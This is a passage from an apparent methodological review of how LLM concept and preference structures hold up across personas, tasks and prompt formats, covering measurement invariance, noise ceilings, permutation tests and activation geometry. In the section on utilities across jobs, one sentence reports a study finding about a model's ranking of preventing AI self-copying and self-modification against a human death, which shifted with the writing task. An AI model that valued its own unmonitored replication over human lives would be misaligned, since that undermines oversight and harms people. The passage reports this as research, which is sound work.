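Psychologists who compare groups of people have a stricter set of tests, known as measurement invariance. They model a person's answer to item i as

$$x_i=\tau_i+\lambda_i\eta+\varepsilon_i$$

where η is the person's level of the trait, λ is the loading, τ is the intercept (the expected answer when the trait is at zero) and ε is noise. They then check whether the groups share more and more of this model.

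The first level, configural invariance, requires the same grouping of items. "I enjoy parties" should belong with the other items on sociability for both simulated 20-year-olds and simulated 70-year-olds. The second, metric invariance, requires the same loadings, so that one more point of sociability raises the answer by the same amount in both groups. The third, scalar invariance, requires the same intercepts. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both groups but the intercept is 2 for the young and 1.4 for the old. A young respondent with a sociability of 2 will answer 3.6, and an old respondent with the same sociability will answer 3.0. Comparing the groups' averages would then suggest that they differ in sociability when they differ only in how often they go to parties.

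Claims about relations among items need the first two levels, while claims that one persona scores higher on a trait also need the third. Equal loadings do not guarantee equal correlations. If simulated 70-year-olds differ less from one another in sociability than other simulated groups do, their answers to the sociability items will correlate less strongly even with the same loadings.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports a first-level check in which "is talkative" and "is reserved" fell into the same group of personality items, as they should, in all four language models. The stricter levels are harder to test. Researchers usually fit a statistical model with and without the added constraint and measure how much the fit worsens. A common limit is a fall of 0.01 in a standard fit index. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried this with 100 simulated respondents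 per language model but left it out of their scores because the fitting program often failed to find a solution for the shorter scales.

### The reliability ceiling and the noise floor

Answers vary from run to run, and this noise lowers the correlation between two matrices even if the structures behind them are identical. The reliability of a matrix is the correlation between two independent measurements of it under the same conditions. The reliability ceiling is the highest correlation that two noisy matrices could be expected to show:

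$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{r_1r_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the ceiling is 0.85, so the correlation of 0.71 in the worked example is 84% of the highest value the experimenter could have observed. The four animal–tool pairs need their own ceiling, since the split between animals and tools probably raises the reliabilities as well. The formula was derived for Pearson correlations and is only approximate for Spearman.

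The reliabilities have to be those of the matrices being compared. In the data of Ogg and colleagues, two people's ratings typically correlated at 0.504, but the human matrix was the average of eight people. The average of k respondents has a reliability of

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

which comes to 0.89 here. GPT-5-mini's simulated participants agreed at about 0.95, so the average of 24 of them contains almost no noise. The ceiling is therefore about 0.94, and the observed 0.776 is 82% of it. Someone who used the figures for individuals would get a ceiling of 0.69, which is lower than the observed correlation.

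Brain researchers often estimate a ceiling from the differences between participants. They correlate each participant's matrix with the group average, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains. The estimate is too high if the average includes that participant and too low if it doesn't, so researchers report both as bounds.

The simplest way to measure noise in a language model is to repeat the experiment with the same prompt. The difference between these runs is the noise floor, and a persona has to produce a larger difference to count as having an effect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the same 30 employee profiles 20 times. Average answers to an item differed by 0.05 points between repeats, compared with 0.26 when they switched the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English. These figures are for average scores, but experimenters can also measure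 noise in structure by correlating the matrices from repeated runs.

But repeating one prompt can make the noise look too small. If the software always picks the most probable token, the repeats will be almost identical, and nearly any change of prompt will exceed the noise floor. Robbani instead built matrices from different wordings of the same demographic description. Their reliability ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the attributes. Including harmless rewordings keeps an experimenter from attributing a change to the persona when any new wording would have caused it.

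### Chance matches and lucky layers

To find out what correlation would arise by chance, experimenters shuffle the concept labels in one matrix and recompute the correlation many times. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles to compare personality scales in a model's activations with those in human answers. Each shuffle has to move a concept's whole row and column together because pairs that share a concept are not independent. In the worked example, an unusual rating habit for "dog" would affect three of the six pairs.

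Four concepts can be arranged in only 24 ways. Four of these arrangements, including the correct one, give a correlation of at least 0.71, so the p-value (the probability of a match at least this good by chance) is 4/24, or 0.17. Swapping hammer with dog and saw with wolf even gives a perfect correlation. A perfect match under the correct labels would have had a p-value of 1/24, or 0.04, so a set this small can barely pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

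A low p-value is weak evidence of stability. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a significant correlation mainly shows that two systems share some information. If the concepts include many animals and tools, the difference between those two categories would be enough to make the correlation significant. A stricter test shuffles labels only within each category. Every shuffled matrix then keeps the difference between animals and tools, so a significant result has to come from finer relations among the concepts.

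Experimenters who report only the best of many layers or attention heads need a further correction. To find out how well the best of 1,024 heads would do by chance, Robbani shuffled the labels, recomputed the correlation for every head, kept the highest, and repeated this 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of these highest correlations was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the combination of attributes. For all six combinations, the highest correlation with the unshuffled labels exceeded the corresponding 95th percentile.

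This correction shows that the best head is better than chance, but its score is still too high. Robbani therefore also chose the head using some of the data and scored it on the rest. For groups defined by age and party, the best correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. Experimenters who search for the layer where two conditions agree most will likewise overestimate stability.

### Removing similarity between the words

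To measure how much of a match reflects only the similarity of the words, researchers build a lexical baseline, a third dissimilarity matrix computed from a simple word or sentence embedding. They then calculate the partial correlation between the two conditions x and y with the baseline z held constant:

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

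Suppose the two conditions correlate at 0.71 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with the baseline. The partial correlation is (0.71 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.55. If each correlates at 0.8 with the baseline, the partial correlation is only 0.19.

The size of the effect depends on the concepts. At one attention head Robbani studied, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for groups defined by education and income, whose labels have an obvious order, but barely changed for groups defined by religion and party. The method removes only the similarities that the chosen embedding captures, and Robbani used a single small sentence encoder.

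Robbani's permutation test shuffled the labels of the survey matrix, which breaks the matrix's relation to the words as well as to the activations. The Freedman–Lane method preserves the relation to the words by predicting one matrix from the baseline and shuffling only the residuals. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) uses this method to separate the structure of symptoms from the wording of a questionnaire.

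Another option is to drop the pairs with the most similar wording. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares relations among personality traits in people and in a model, and finds a correlation of 0.708 after removing clusters of closely related traits. Dropping pairs is easier to explain than a partial correlation, but it leaves weaker similarities in wording in place.

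### Testing for stability

Researchers sometimes conclude that a structure is stable because the difference between conditions was not statistically significant. A small or noisy experiment often finds no significant difference even when the true difference is large. In the employee sample of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, for example, men and women did not differ significantly on any of 12 scales. But for a typical scale, the study could reliably detect only demographic differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so a difference of 0.3 could easily have gone unnoticed.

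Suppose the reliability ceiling is 0.90 and the correlation between the persona and no-persona matrices is 0.80. The shortfall is 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the shortfall is not statistically significant, but it also extends to 0.25, so the experiment cannot rule out a substantial change in structure.

An equivalence test instead assumes that the structure is unstable unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting the data, the experimenters choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would still call stable, such as 0.05. They conclude that the structure is stable only if the data rule out a larger shortfall. At the usual 5% error rate, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval must be below the margin. The experiment above fails this test. A larger experiment might find a shortfall of 0.03 with a 90% interval from 0.015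 to 0.045. That shortfall is significantly different from zero, so the persona does change the structure, but by little enough to count as stable.

Experimenters have to set the margin in advance, because otherwise they could widen it until their result passed. They should also justify its size, for example by basing it on the shortfall that harmless rewordings produce, or on a fraction of the difference between two people who rate the same concepts. The finer relations need their own margin, because the animal–tool split could hide changes in them if one margin covered the whole matrix.

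The confidence interval also has to match the claim. Repeating the runs shows how much the result varies for these particular concepts. To make a claim about animals and tools in general, experimenters should also resample the concepts many times, drawing each new set from the original list with replacement and recomputing the shortfall. They draw whole concepts instead of single pairs, for the same reason as in the permutation test, and leave out any pair made up of a concept and its own duplicate. With only four concepts, the interval would be too wide to support any conclusion about stability.

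## How changing the task affects the structure in a model's answers

An experimenter could change a similarity-rating task on animals and tools by asking "how alike" instead of "how similar", by collecting odd-one-out choices instead of ratings, or by having the model compare the same things while it writes a news article. A structure that persists through the first change may not persist through the others, so it helps to order the changes from smallest to largest.

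| Size | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Wording, language, option order or labels | "Which do you prefer?" becomes "Which would you select?" |
| Small | The permitted answers | The model may now answer "no preference" |
| Medium | The kind of judgment | Odd-one-out choices replace ratings |
| Large | The surrounding job | The model makes its choice while writing a vlog script |

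This order is based on how much of the model's task changes. It doesn't always match the size of the effect on the answers, because some small changes have large effects.

A change of task can also preserve some levels of structure while altering others. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 3 for a cure for a disease, 1.5 for saving 100 dogs, 1.4 for saving 100 cats and −1 for owing $10,000, with "nothing changes" fixed at 0. After a change of task, the utilities are 3, 0.6, 0.7 and −1. The broad grouping is intact, with the cure at the top and the debt at the bottom, but the fine order has changed because cats now rank above dogs. The ratios have also changed, since the cure's utility was twice that of saving the dogs and is now five times as large. Despite these changes, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of utilities is 0.96.

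### Rewording, translation and option order

Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known claim that preference structure survives small changes. They argue that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as models grow. In the largest models they tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triads formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model could still be consistent under one prompt and rank the same options differently under another, so they also computed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under several variations of the prompt.

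The researchers translated the questions from English into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean. They also changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". In another test, they put the question after a long software engineering log. The utilities correlated highly across the versions in each test. Correlations also stayed above 0.99 when the researchers changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

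These results are good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on English or on the letters A and B. They are weaker evidence about the finer levels, because the outcomes range from trivial gifts to global events, and a few extreme outcomes can keep a correlation high even when outcomes close together in the ranking switch order. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the correlations with those of randomly generated utilities, but almost any shared structure would produce higher correlations than that baseline. The software log is also a limited test of context, because it surrounds the question with unrelated text and the choice between outcomes plays no part in the coding job.

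Individual answers can be much more sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the response options, and separately had the models answer with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

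The two studies are compatible. Each utility in the first study draws on many comparisons, and averaging over both option orders removes much of the position bias before the fit. A single survey answer isn't averaged in this way. Experimenters who work with single ratings therefore can't assume their results are as robust as fitted utilities, and should vary the response format.

### Allowing the model not to choose

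Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries on a four-point scale and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o again favored some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it answered "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

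Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. It's also possible that the model has a slight leaning that shows only when it can't avoid the question, as a person who believes that all lives are equal might still favor some countries when pressed. The neutral answers can't rule this out, since a scale can't reveal any structure when every answer on it is the same. The experiment does establish that the ranking of countries depends on the format, so anyone who reports the ranking should say that the model had to choose.

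*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. When the models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, the value rankings from the two tasks agreed much better, because the neutral option filtered out weak preferences. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the rank correlation fell to around zero or below.

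The first result suggests that a stability test should collect answers both with and without a neutral option. The order is most reliable for pairs where the model chooses one item over the other in both formats. The second result shows that a correlation near zero may mean the model did not rank the items in one condition, rather than that it ranked them differently.

### Three tasks and thirty concepts

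The classic comparison of different kinds of judgment is the 2023 study by Suresh and colleagues. They used 30 concepts, half of them tools, such as hammer and anvil, and half reptiles and amphibians, such as gecko and toad. For people, they assembled three sets of data:

- In Belgium, 1,003 people had listed features of these and other concepts in Dutch, and four raters had checked which concepts had which features.
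- In the United States, 18 online workers made 3,600 triplet judgments, deciding which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- Another 10 American workers rated all 435 pairs for similarity from 1 to 7.

Suresh and colleagues compared maps of the three sets by squared Procrustes correlation. The values were 0.96 for features and triplets, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and ratings. These are high given that the data also differed in language and country, and that the features were collected more than a decade apart from the other two sets.

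They then gave the same three tasks to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the start of the decade. GPT-3 listed features for each concept five times, which produced 580 distinct features. It then answered a yes/no question for every concept and feature, and the number of filled cells in the table rose from 786 to 7,845. For the triplets it saw the same questions as the American workers, and for the ratings the same 435 pairs. This is how much of the variation in people's maps each of GPT-3's maps accounted for:

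| GPT-3's task | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pairwise ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's pairwise ratings were the least consistent with its answers on the other tasks. The map from these ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either the feature map or the triplet map. Those two maps agreed with each other at 72%, the same as the lowest of the three human figures but well below the 96% for the same two tasks in people.

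Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may have no coherent conceptual core, and that its structure depends on how the experimenter asks. They also write that the triplet structure did not align with people's features, although their own results put the match at 82%. The table seems to support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. If it had a separate, well-formed structure for each task, its ratings should have matched people's ratings well and differed from its own triplets, but they matched people's ratings at only 51%. The reliability of GPT-3's ratings would help to settle the question, but the study reports reliability only for people's ratings (0.98).

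Much of the human agreement could also come from the split between tools and reptiles, since large distances dominate the Procrustes correlation. People's triplets and ratings showed a strong split between the two groups and little structure within each. Within each category, GPT-3's structure did change between tasks. Its features grouped turtle with tortoise and set crocodiles apart from snakes, much as people's did, but the arrangement looked very different in its triplets.

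Two smaller models from Google, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, did only the triplet and rating tasks. Their structures also agreed poorly across tasks, but some of their answers suggest that they couldn't do the tasks at all. When asked which was more similar to a shovel, both chose an alligator over a spanner, and the ratings of FLAN-T5 XXL didn't separate tools from reptiles. Having models reason in writing before they answered brought their structures closer to people's, but it improved agreement between tasks in only some models, and none reached the human level.

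### Newer models and other judgments

Nobody appears to have repeated this three-task comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers still treat the result as a general fact about language models. For example, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites it for the claim that concepts are consistent in humans but depend on the task in models.

There is indirect evidence that models have improved at pairwise ratings, the weakest of the three tasks. The ratings that Ogg and colleagues collected from GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.776 with people's. The squared correlation is about 60%, compared with 51% for GPT-3, but the comparison is rough because the concepts and the measure were different. More importantly, agreeing well with people on one task doesn't show that a model's answers have the same structure across tasks. Testing that would require giving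 a current model all three.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with two kinds of judgment, forced choice and free association. Eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did both tasks for 5,000 common nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials. In forced choice, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Each noun had 313 such trials, which covered all the other nouns. In free association, the model saw only the noun and produced five associated words, and each noun had 126 trials. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar responses.

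The researchers compared the structure from each task with the similarities among the nouns in the models' activations. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Two structures with these correlations to a third could correlate with each other at anything from −0.81 to 0.97, so the difference doesn't show that the two tasks draw on different structures.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to how the tasks sample the structure. Forced choice makes the model consider every other noun, including distant ones. Free association produces only the words that come up most readily, so most pairs of nouns share few responses and their measured similarity is mostly noise. The results for nearest neighbors support this explanation. Among each noun's five nearest neighbors in the activations, forced choice recovered 20% and free association 18%. Among the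 200 nearest, forced choice recovered 29% and free association less than 18%. The gap in correlation was also much smaller for concrete nouns such as plants, animals and foods (about 0.13) than for abstract ones (about 0.30).

Two tasks can therefore give different matrices because one of them measures distant relations badly, so close and distant pairs need separate reliability ceilings.

### A different surrounding job

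People seldom ask language models to rank outcomes in isolation, so a model's preferences usually matter because they affect another task, such as which country a travel article recommends. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences stay the same across writing tasks. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or in a neutral condition with no writing task.

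A line before each question stated the task, for example "You are writing a reddit post." Another line, after the options, instructed the model to do the task and choose an option. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its answer, so it had room to do the task.

The first experiment ranked 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. Each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in both orders. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. Five models, six traits and ten pairs of contexts gave 300 tests, of which 37% were significant. At the threshold they used, chance alone would give about 5%. For the subjective traits, 40% of tests were significant, compared with 31% for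 the other two. The test combines results from all pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and some changes may have gone undetected.

### The control for paraphrase and temperature

Changing the context also changes the wording of the prompt, and a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run. Trhlik and colleagues therefore repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with two smaller changes. First, they reworded the lines that set the context, for example by replacing "writing" with "composing". Then they restored the original wording and varied the sampling temperature. They applied the same statistical test each time.

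| Change, Llama-3.3-70B | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording of the context lines | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |

Temperature had no more effect than chance, and rewording had little. On the four subjective traits, country rankings from the two wordings correlated at 0.98 on average, compared with 0.92 for rankings from different contexts. The context therefore has an effect beyond its wording, but a correlation of 0.92 means that the rankings stayed mostly the same.

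The number of significant comparisons does not reliably indicate the size of the effect. With the reworded lines, 31 of the 60 context comparisons were significant, up from 22 with the original wording. When the model had to answer immediately, without writing anything first, 41 were significant, although the shifts between the Global North and the Global South were smaller. The model's choices had become more consistent, which made small differences easier to detect.

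The researchers tried the rewording control on only one model and only for countries, and the change in wording was much milder than a translation into Korean. The result supports the claim that a new task changes country rankings more than a near-synonym does, but it is still unknown whether a new task also has more effect than a thorough rewrite of the question.

### Utilities across jobs

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved in different regions, animals saved and nuclear war. They asked about every pair in every context and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. "No change" always had a utility of zero, as in the example with the dogs and cats.

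The 50 outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two. But on average, 21.9% of the ranks shifted significantly between a pair of contexts, and 60.8% of the outcomes shifted between at least one pair. World events were the most stable, with 7% of ranks shifting, because nuclear war and mass extinction rank near the bottom in any job. For human lives, 24% of ranks shifted, and for animals, 34% did.

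Some of these shifts affect conclusions about safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other contexts, so a researcher who used only the neutral prompt would have missed this.

The ratios between utilities changed most. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median across pairs averaged 2.47 over the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One outcome's utility might thus be twice another's in a news article and five times the other's in a vlog, with their order unchanged.

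The figure of 2.47 overstates the difference between two typical contexts because it compares the two most extreme of five. The average factor between two contexts was 1.55. Noise also inflates the figure, since the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if context had no effect. There is no noise floor or paraphrase control to compare the ratios with. When Qwen3-30B answered without writing anything first, its median ratio fell from above 2.3 to 1.36. Trhlik and colleagues think the written reasoning amplifies the effect of context, but it could also add noise, as it did in the country experiment.

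Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to a model's utilities for different quantities and calculated exchange rates from them, meaning how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. If the utilities change from task to task, these exchange rates probably change too. The result does not show directly by how much, because a ratio between two utilities is a different measure.

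### Whether a new job is also a new persona

These experiments are meant to change only the task, but task and persona are hard to separate. A vlog script is in the first person, so the model has to write as the person who will deliver it. All five models ranked countries in the Global South higher for the vlog than in their average context, and countries in the Global North higher in the neutral context. The task may have changed which countries the models favored, or the models may have written what a typical vlogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. An experimenter could try to separate task from persona by specifying the same author in every condition, such as a 40-year-old teacher who writes both the article and the vlog.

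Khan and colleagues found that even closely related roles can change a model's preferences. They had models compare pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The model acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, who should all agree on what makes a good letter. The role significantly changed preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, including long-term versus short-term orientation. Because the shifts were uneven across dimensions, the profile of preferences changed as well as its average. The effects of role ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 on the same statistic for switching between scales with four, five and six points.

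### Pressure and incentives

Different framings can also move the same value in opposite directions. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) places models in situations where two values compete. Under pressure, models gave more weight to security and to reaching goals, and less to pleasure and exploration. Self-direction also lost priority under pressure, but the models defended it when the prompt presented it negatively. Achievement gained priority under pressure, but the models remained open to criticism of it. A value that is stable under one change is therefore not necessarily part of a fixed core. A language model judge produced all the scores, and the researchers checked it against human annotators and the models' own ratings.

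A model's preference order can also stay consistent across comparisons without visibly affecting its other work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the researchers ranked outcomes for each model, then gave it four kinds of writing task. In one version of the prompt, success would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other, an outcome it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which version each piece of writing came from did not find the work for preferred outcomes any better. The experiment gives no reason to think that the rankings, which described how each model compares outcomes, also describe what makes it try harder.

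### What to report

A claim that structure survived a change of task should specify the level at which the structure held and what the change was. "The model's utilities are stable across contexts" is too vague to check. A usable version would be that across four writing jobs and a neutral prompt, the broad order of 50 outcomes held, but on average about a fifth of individual ranks shifted between two contexts, and ratios between utilities were not stable. Readers could rely on that structure to tell whether a model prefers a cure to a debt, but not how much money it would trade for a life.

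The same applies to a claim of instability. GPT-3's ratings agreed poorly with its other answers because the kind of judgment changed, so the poor agreement doesn't show that rewording a rating question would have disrupted the structure.

Experimenters also can't test only the largest task change and assume that smaller ones are safe. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same when the task changed from a school essay to a vlog, but adding one point to a rating scale erased GPT-4o's ranking of 11 countries. A test should include at least one change of each size that matters for the intended use, and a noise floor for each level of structure. If the test also compares personas, the task changes provide a scale for judging the personas' effects. A persona's effect is small, even if statistically significant, when it changes fine ranks less than switching from ratings to triplets does.

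## How changing the task affects internal representations

GPT-3's similarity ratings disagreed with its answers on other tasks, but Suresh and colleagues could not check whether the relations among the concepts had changed inside the model or only how the model turned them into answers. Researchers who can read a model's activations can check this directly.

Xu and colleagues used a reverse dictionary task, in which LLaMA3-70B inferred words such as "moon" from descriptions. The word never appears in the question, so the model has to build the concept from the description. It named the right object 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24, and its accuracy rose as its internal structure became more stable.

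In another test, Xu and colleagues included the description they were about to ask about among the examples, but paired it with a wrong label, such as a random word. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it switched to the right word. The examples seem to establish what the task is, after which the structure settles. But the task never changed, so this test doesn't show that the structure is stable across tasks.

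### Same relation, different question format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, also changed the format of the question. They studied seven relations between words, including antonym (hot–cold), category (apple–fruit) and past tense (run–ran). Each relation appeared in open-ended questions in English and in French, and in multiple-choice questions in English, with 50 prompts for each combination of relation, format and language. Every prompt began with a few solved examples. They built two kinds of vector from the attention heads of four models.

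They used activation patching to find the heads for the first kind, function vectors. This method copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples (hot–cold, big–small). Then they mismatched the pairs (house–cold, eagle–small) and inserted one head's average output into the new run. If the correct answer became more probable, that head helped to produce it. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

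To build concept vectors, they chose attention heads by representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table that had a 1 for pairs with the same relation, even if their formats differed, and a 0 for all other pairs. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations.

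For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions had a cosine similarity close to zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors instead grouped by relation, although the type of question still had some influence. In all four models, the five highest-ranked heads for function vectors were different from the five for concept vectors.

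The concept vectors group as they do partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose heads whose outputs did not depend on format. A steering experiment gives more independent evidence. The researchers wrote prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with a word such as "salty", then added an antonym vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B and recorded which next tokens gained the most probability.

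| Vector added | From English questions | From French questions | From multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" (+56 points) | Pieces of French words (+31 and +27) | An opening bracket (+53) |
| Concept vector | "sweet" (+49) | "sweet" (+54) | "sweet" (+35) |

The two methods select for different things. Patching selects heads that make the right next token more probable, and the right token depends on the format, so heads that drive the answer can be expected to carry information about the format. This format dependence is not limited to answer letters, because the function vectors still grouped by format when the correct answer to a multiple-choice question was the word itself.

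The more stable vectors also have less influence. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, and patching did not identify their heads even when the researchers copied activations from one format into another. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect a relation that other heads then apply, or may be a backup. Either way, an experimenter who selects the most stable heads could end up studying a part of the model that contributes little to its usual answers.

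### Moving vectors and changing relations

Vectors can move a long way without changing their relations to one another, so near-orthogonal vectors don't prove that the structure changed. For example, we could plot four concepts by how much each is a tool (first coordinate) and how dangerous it is (second coordinate), with dog at (1, 1), wolf at (1, 2), hammer at (4, 1) and saw at (4, 2).

A new task might shift all four points five units to the right, which changes every vector but keeps the distances between points the same. Or it might rotate the points a quarter turn around the origin, which puts dog at (−1, 1), wolf at (−2, 1), hammer at (−1, 4) and saw at (−2, 4). Each vector is now orthogonal to its original, but dog and wolf are still 1 unit apart, and dog and hammer are still 3 units apart.

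Other changes do affect the relations. If the task multiplies only the danger coordinate by four, dog ends up closer to hammer than to wolf. The task might also mix the coordinates, for example by adding twice the danger coordinate to the first one. Dog then moves to (3, 1), wolf to (5, 2), hammer to (6, 1) and saw to (8, 2), so wolf's nearest neighbor is now hammer.

| Change | Dog–wolf | Dog–hammer | Wolf–hammer |
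|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Slide or quarter turn | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Stretch danger fourfold | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Add twice the danger to the first coordinate | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The vectors for Opiełka and colleagues' seven relations could thus form the same pattern in both formats but point in different directions. Testing this would require comparing the distances among the seven vectors in one format with the distances in the other, because comparing each vector with its counterpart cannot reveal a shared pattern. The same applies to trait vectors that researchers extract under different personas.

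### What kind of change a prompt makes

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how much of a prompt's effect consists of each kind of change. In one of their six datasets, language models read 1,920 short stories that combined eight topics with eight emotions. The models read each story once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in every layer. They then looked for a single map that would turn the topic-question vector x of any story into its emotion-question vector:

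$$f(x)=b+(x-a)M$$

The vectors a and b shift the points, and the matrix M determines how else the map can change them. If M is the identity matrix, the map can only shift the points. In the next version, M can rotate or reflect the points and scale them all equally. In another, it can scale each axis separately after the rotation. If M can be any matrix, the map is a general affine map, which can also mix the coordinates. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tried a small neural network, which can bend the space. They fitted each map on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the rest.

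The two prompts produced nearly the same activations in early layers, and the difference grew with depth. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for longer contexts, which restructured the middle and late layers but not the early ones. Shifting all activations by the same vector explained the largest share of the difference between the two prompts. The added flexibility of a general affine map explained the second largest share, and rotation with uniform scaling explained the third.

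Shifting, rotating or uniformly resizing the representations cannot change which items are closest to each other. Under the second prompt, items with the same answer, such as stories expressing the same emotion, moved closer together. Stretching each axis separately reproduced some of this change, the general affine map reproduced nearly all of it, and the neural network added a little more. Most of the movement therefore preserved the relations between items, while a smaller part changed them according to the question.

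Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether these maps could change a model's answers. They ran a model on the first prompt, replaced the activations at one layer with the mapped version, and let the model continue. In one example, a vision-language model saw photographs with the question "What is the capital of France?" and answered "Paris". The target prompt asked how many people were in the image. A slide alone changed the answer to "two", almost regardless of the photograph. A slide combined with rotation and resizing produced counts that varied with the photograph, and most of them matched the model's answers with the real activations from the counting prompt.

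Later layers read information from particular directions, so a rotation of the representations can change the model's answers even though it preserves the relations among the items. A stable dissimilarity matrix therefore does not guarantee stable answers.

Changing the question also changed its wording, so the researchers tried three paraphrases of the emotion question. In Llama-3-8B, maps fitted to the paraphrases predicted activations under the original question about as well as a map fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. The change in activations therefore depended mostly on the question's meaning. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) look for directions along which activations vary a lot when the meaning of a text changes but little when only its wording does. Experimenters could remove the effects of wording more directly by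 comparing two tasks along these directions alone.

These activations come from the last token of the prompt, where the model also represents the answer it is about to give. The joyful stories might therefore move closer together only because they all lead to the answer "joy".

### A rotation that carries the answer with it

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) separated the concept from the preparation of the answer. They gave a Gemma model addition and subtraction problems, as text or as images of the same text. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they found 22 directions in the residual stream that controlled the answer. Swapping the activations along these directions between two problems usually made the model give the other problem's answer.

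For the same arithmetic operation, directions found with one type of input, text or images, recovered only 53.2% of the effect of the other type's own directions. After a single rotation and a uniform resizing, they recovered 91.4%, and allowing any linear map raised this only to 96.3%. Resizing without rotation recovered almost nothing. The numbers were therefore related to each other in nearly the same way for text and images, but lay along different directions. Switching between addition and subtraction made less difference than switching between text and images. Within one type of input, unadjusted directions from one operation recovered 77.3% of the effect in the other.

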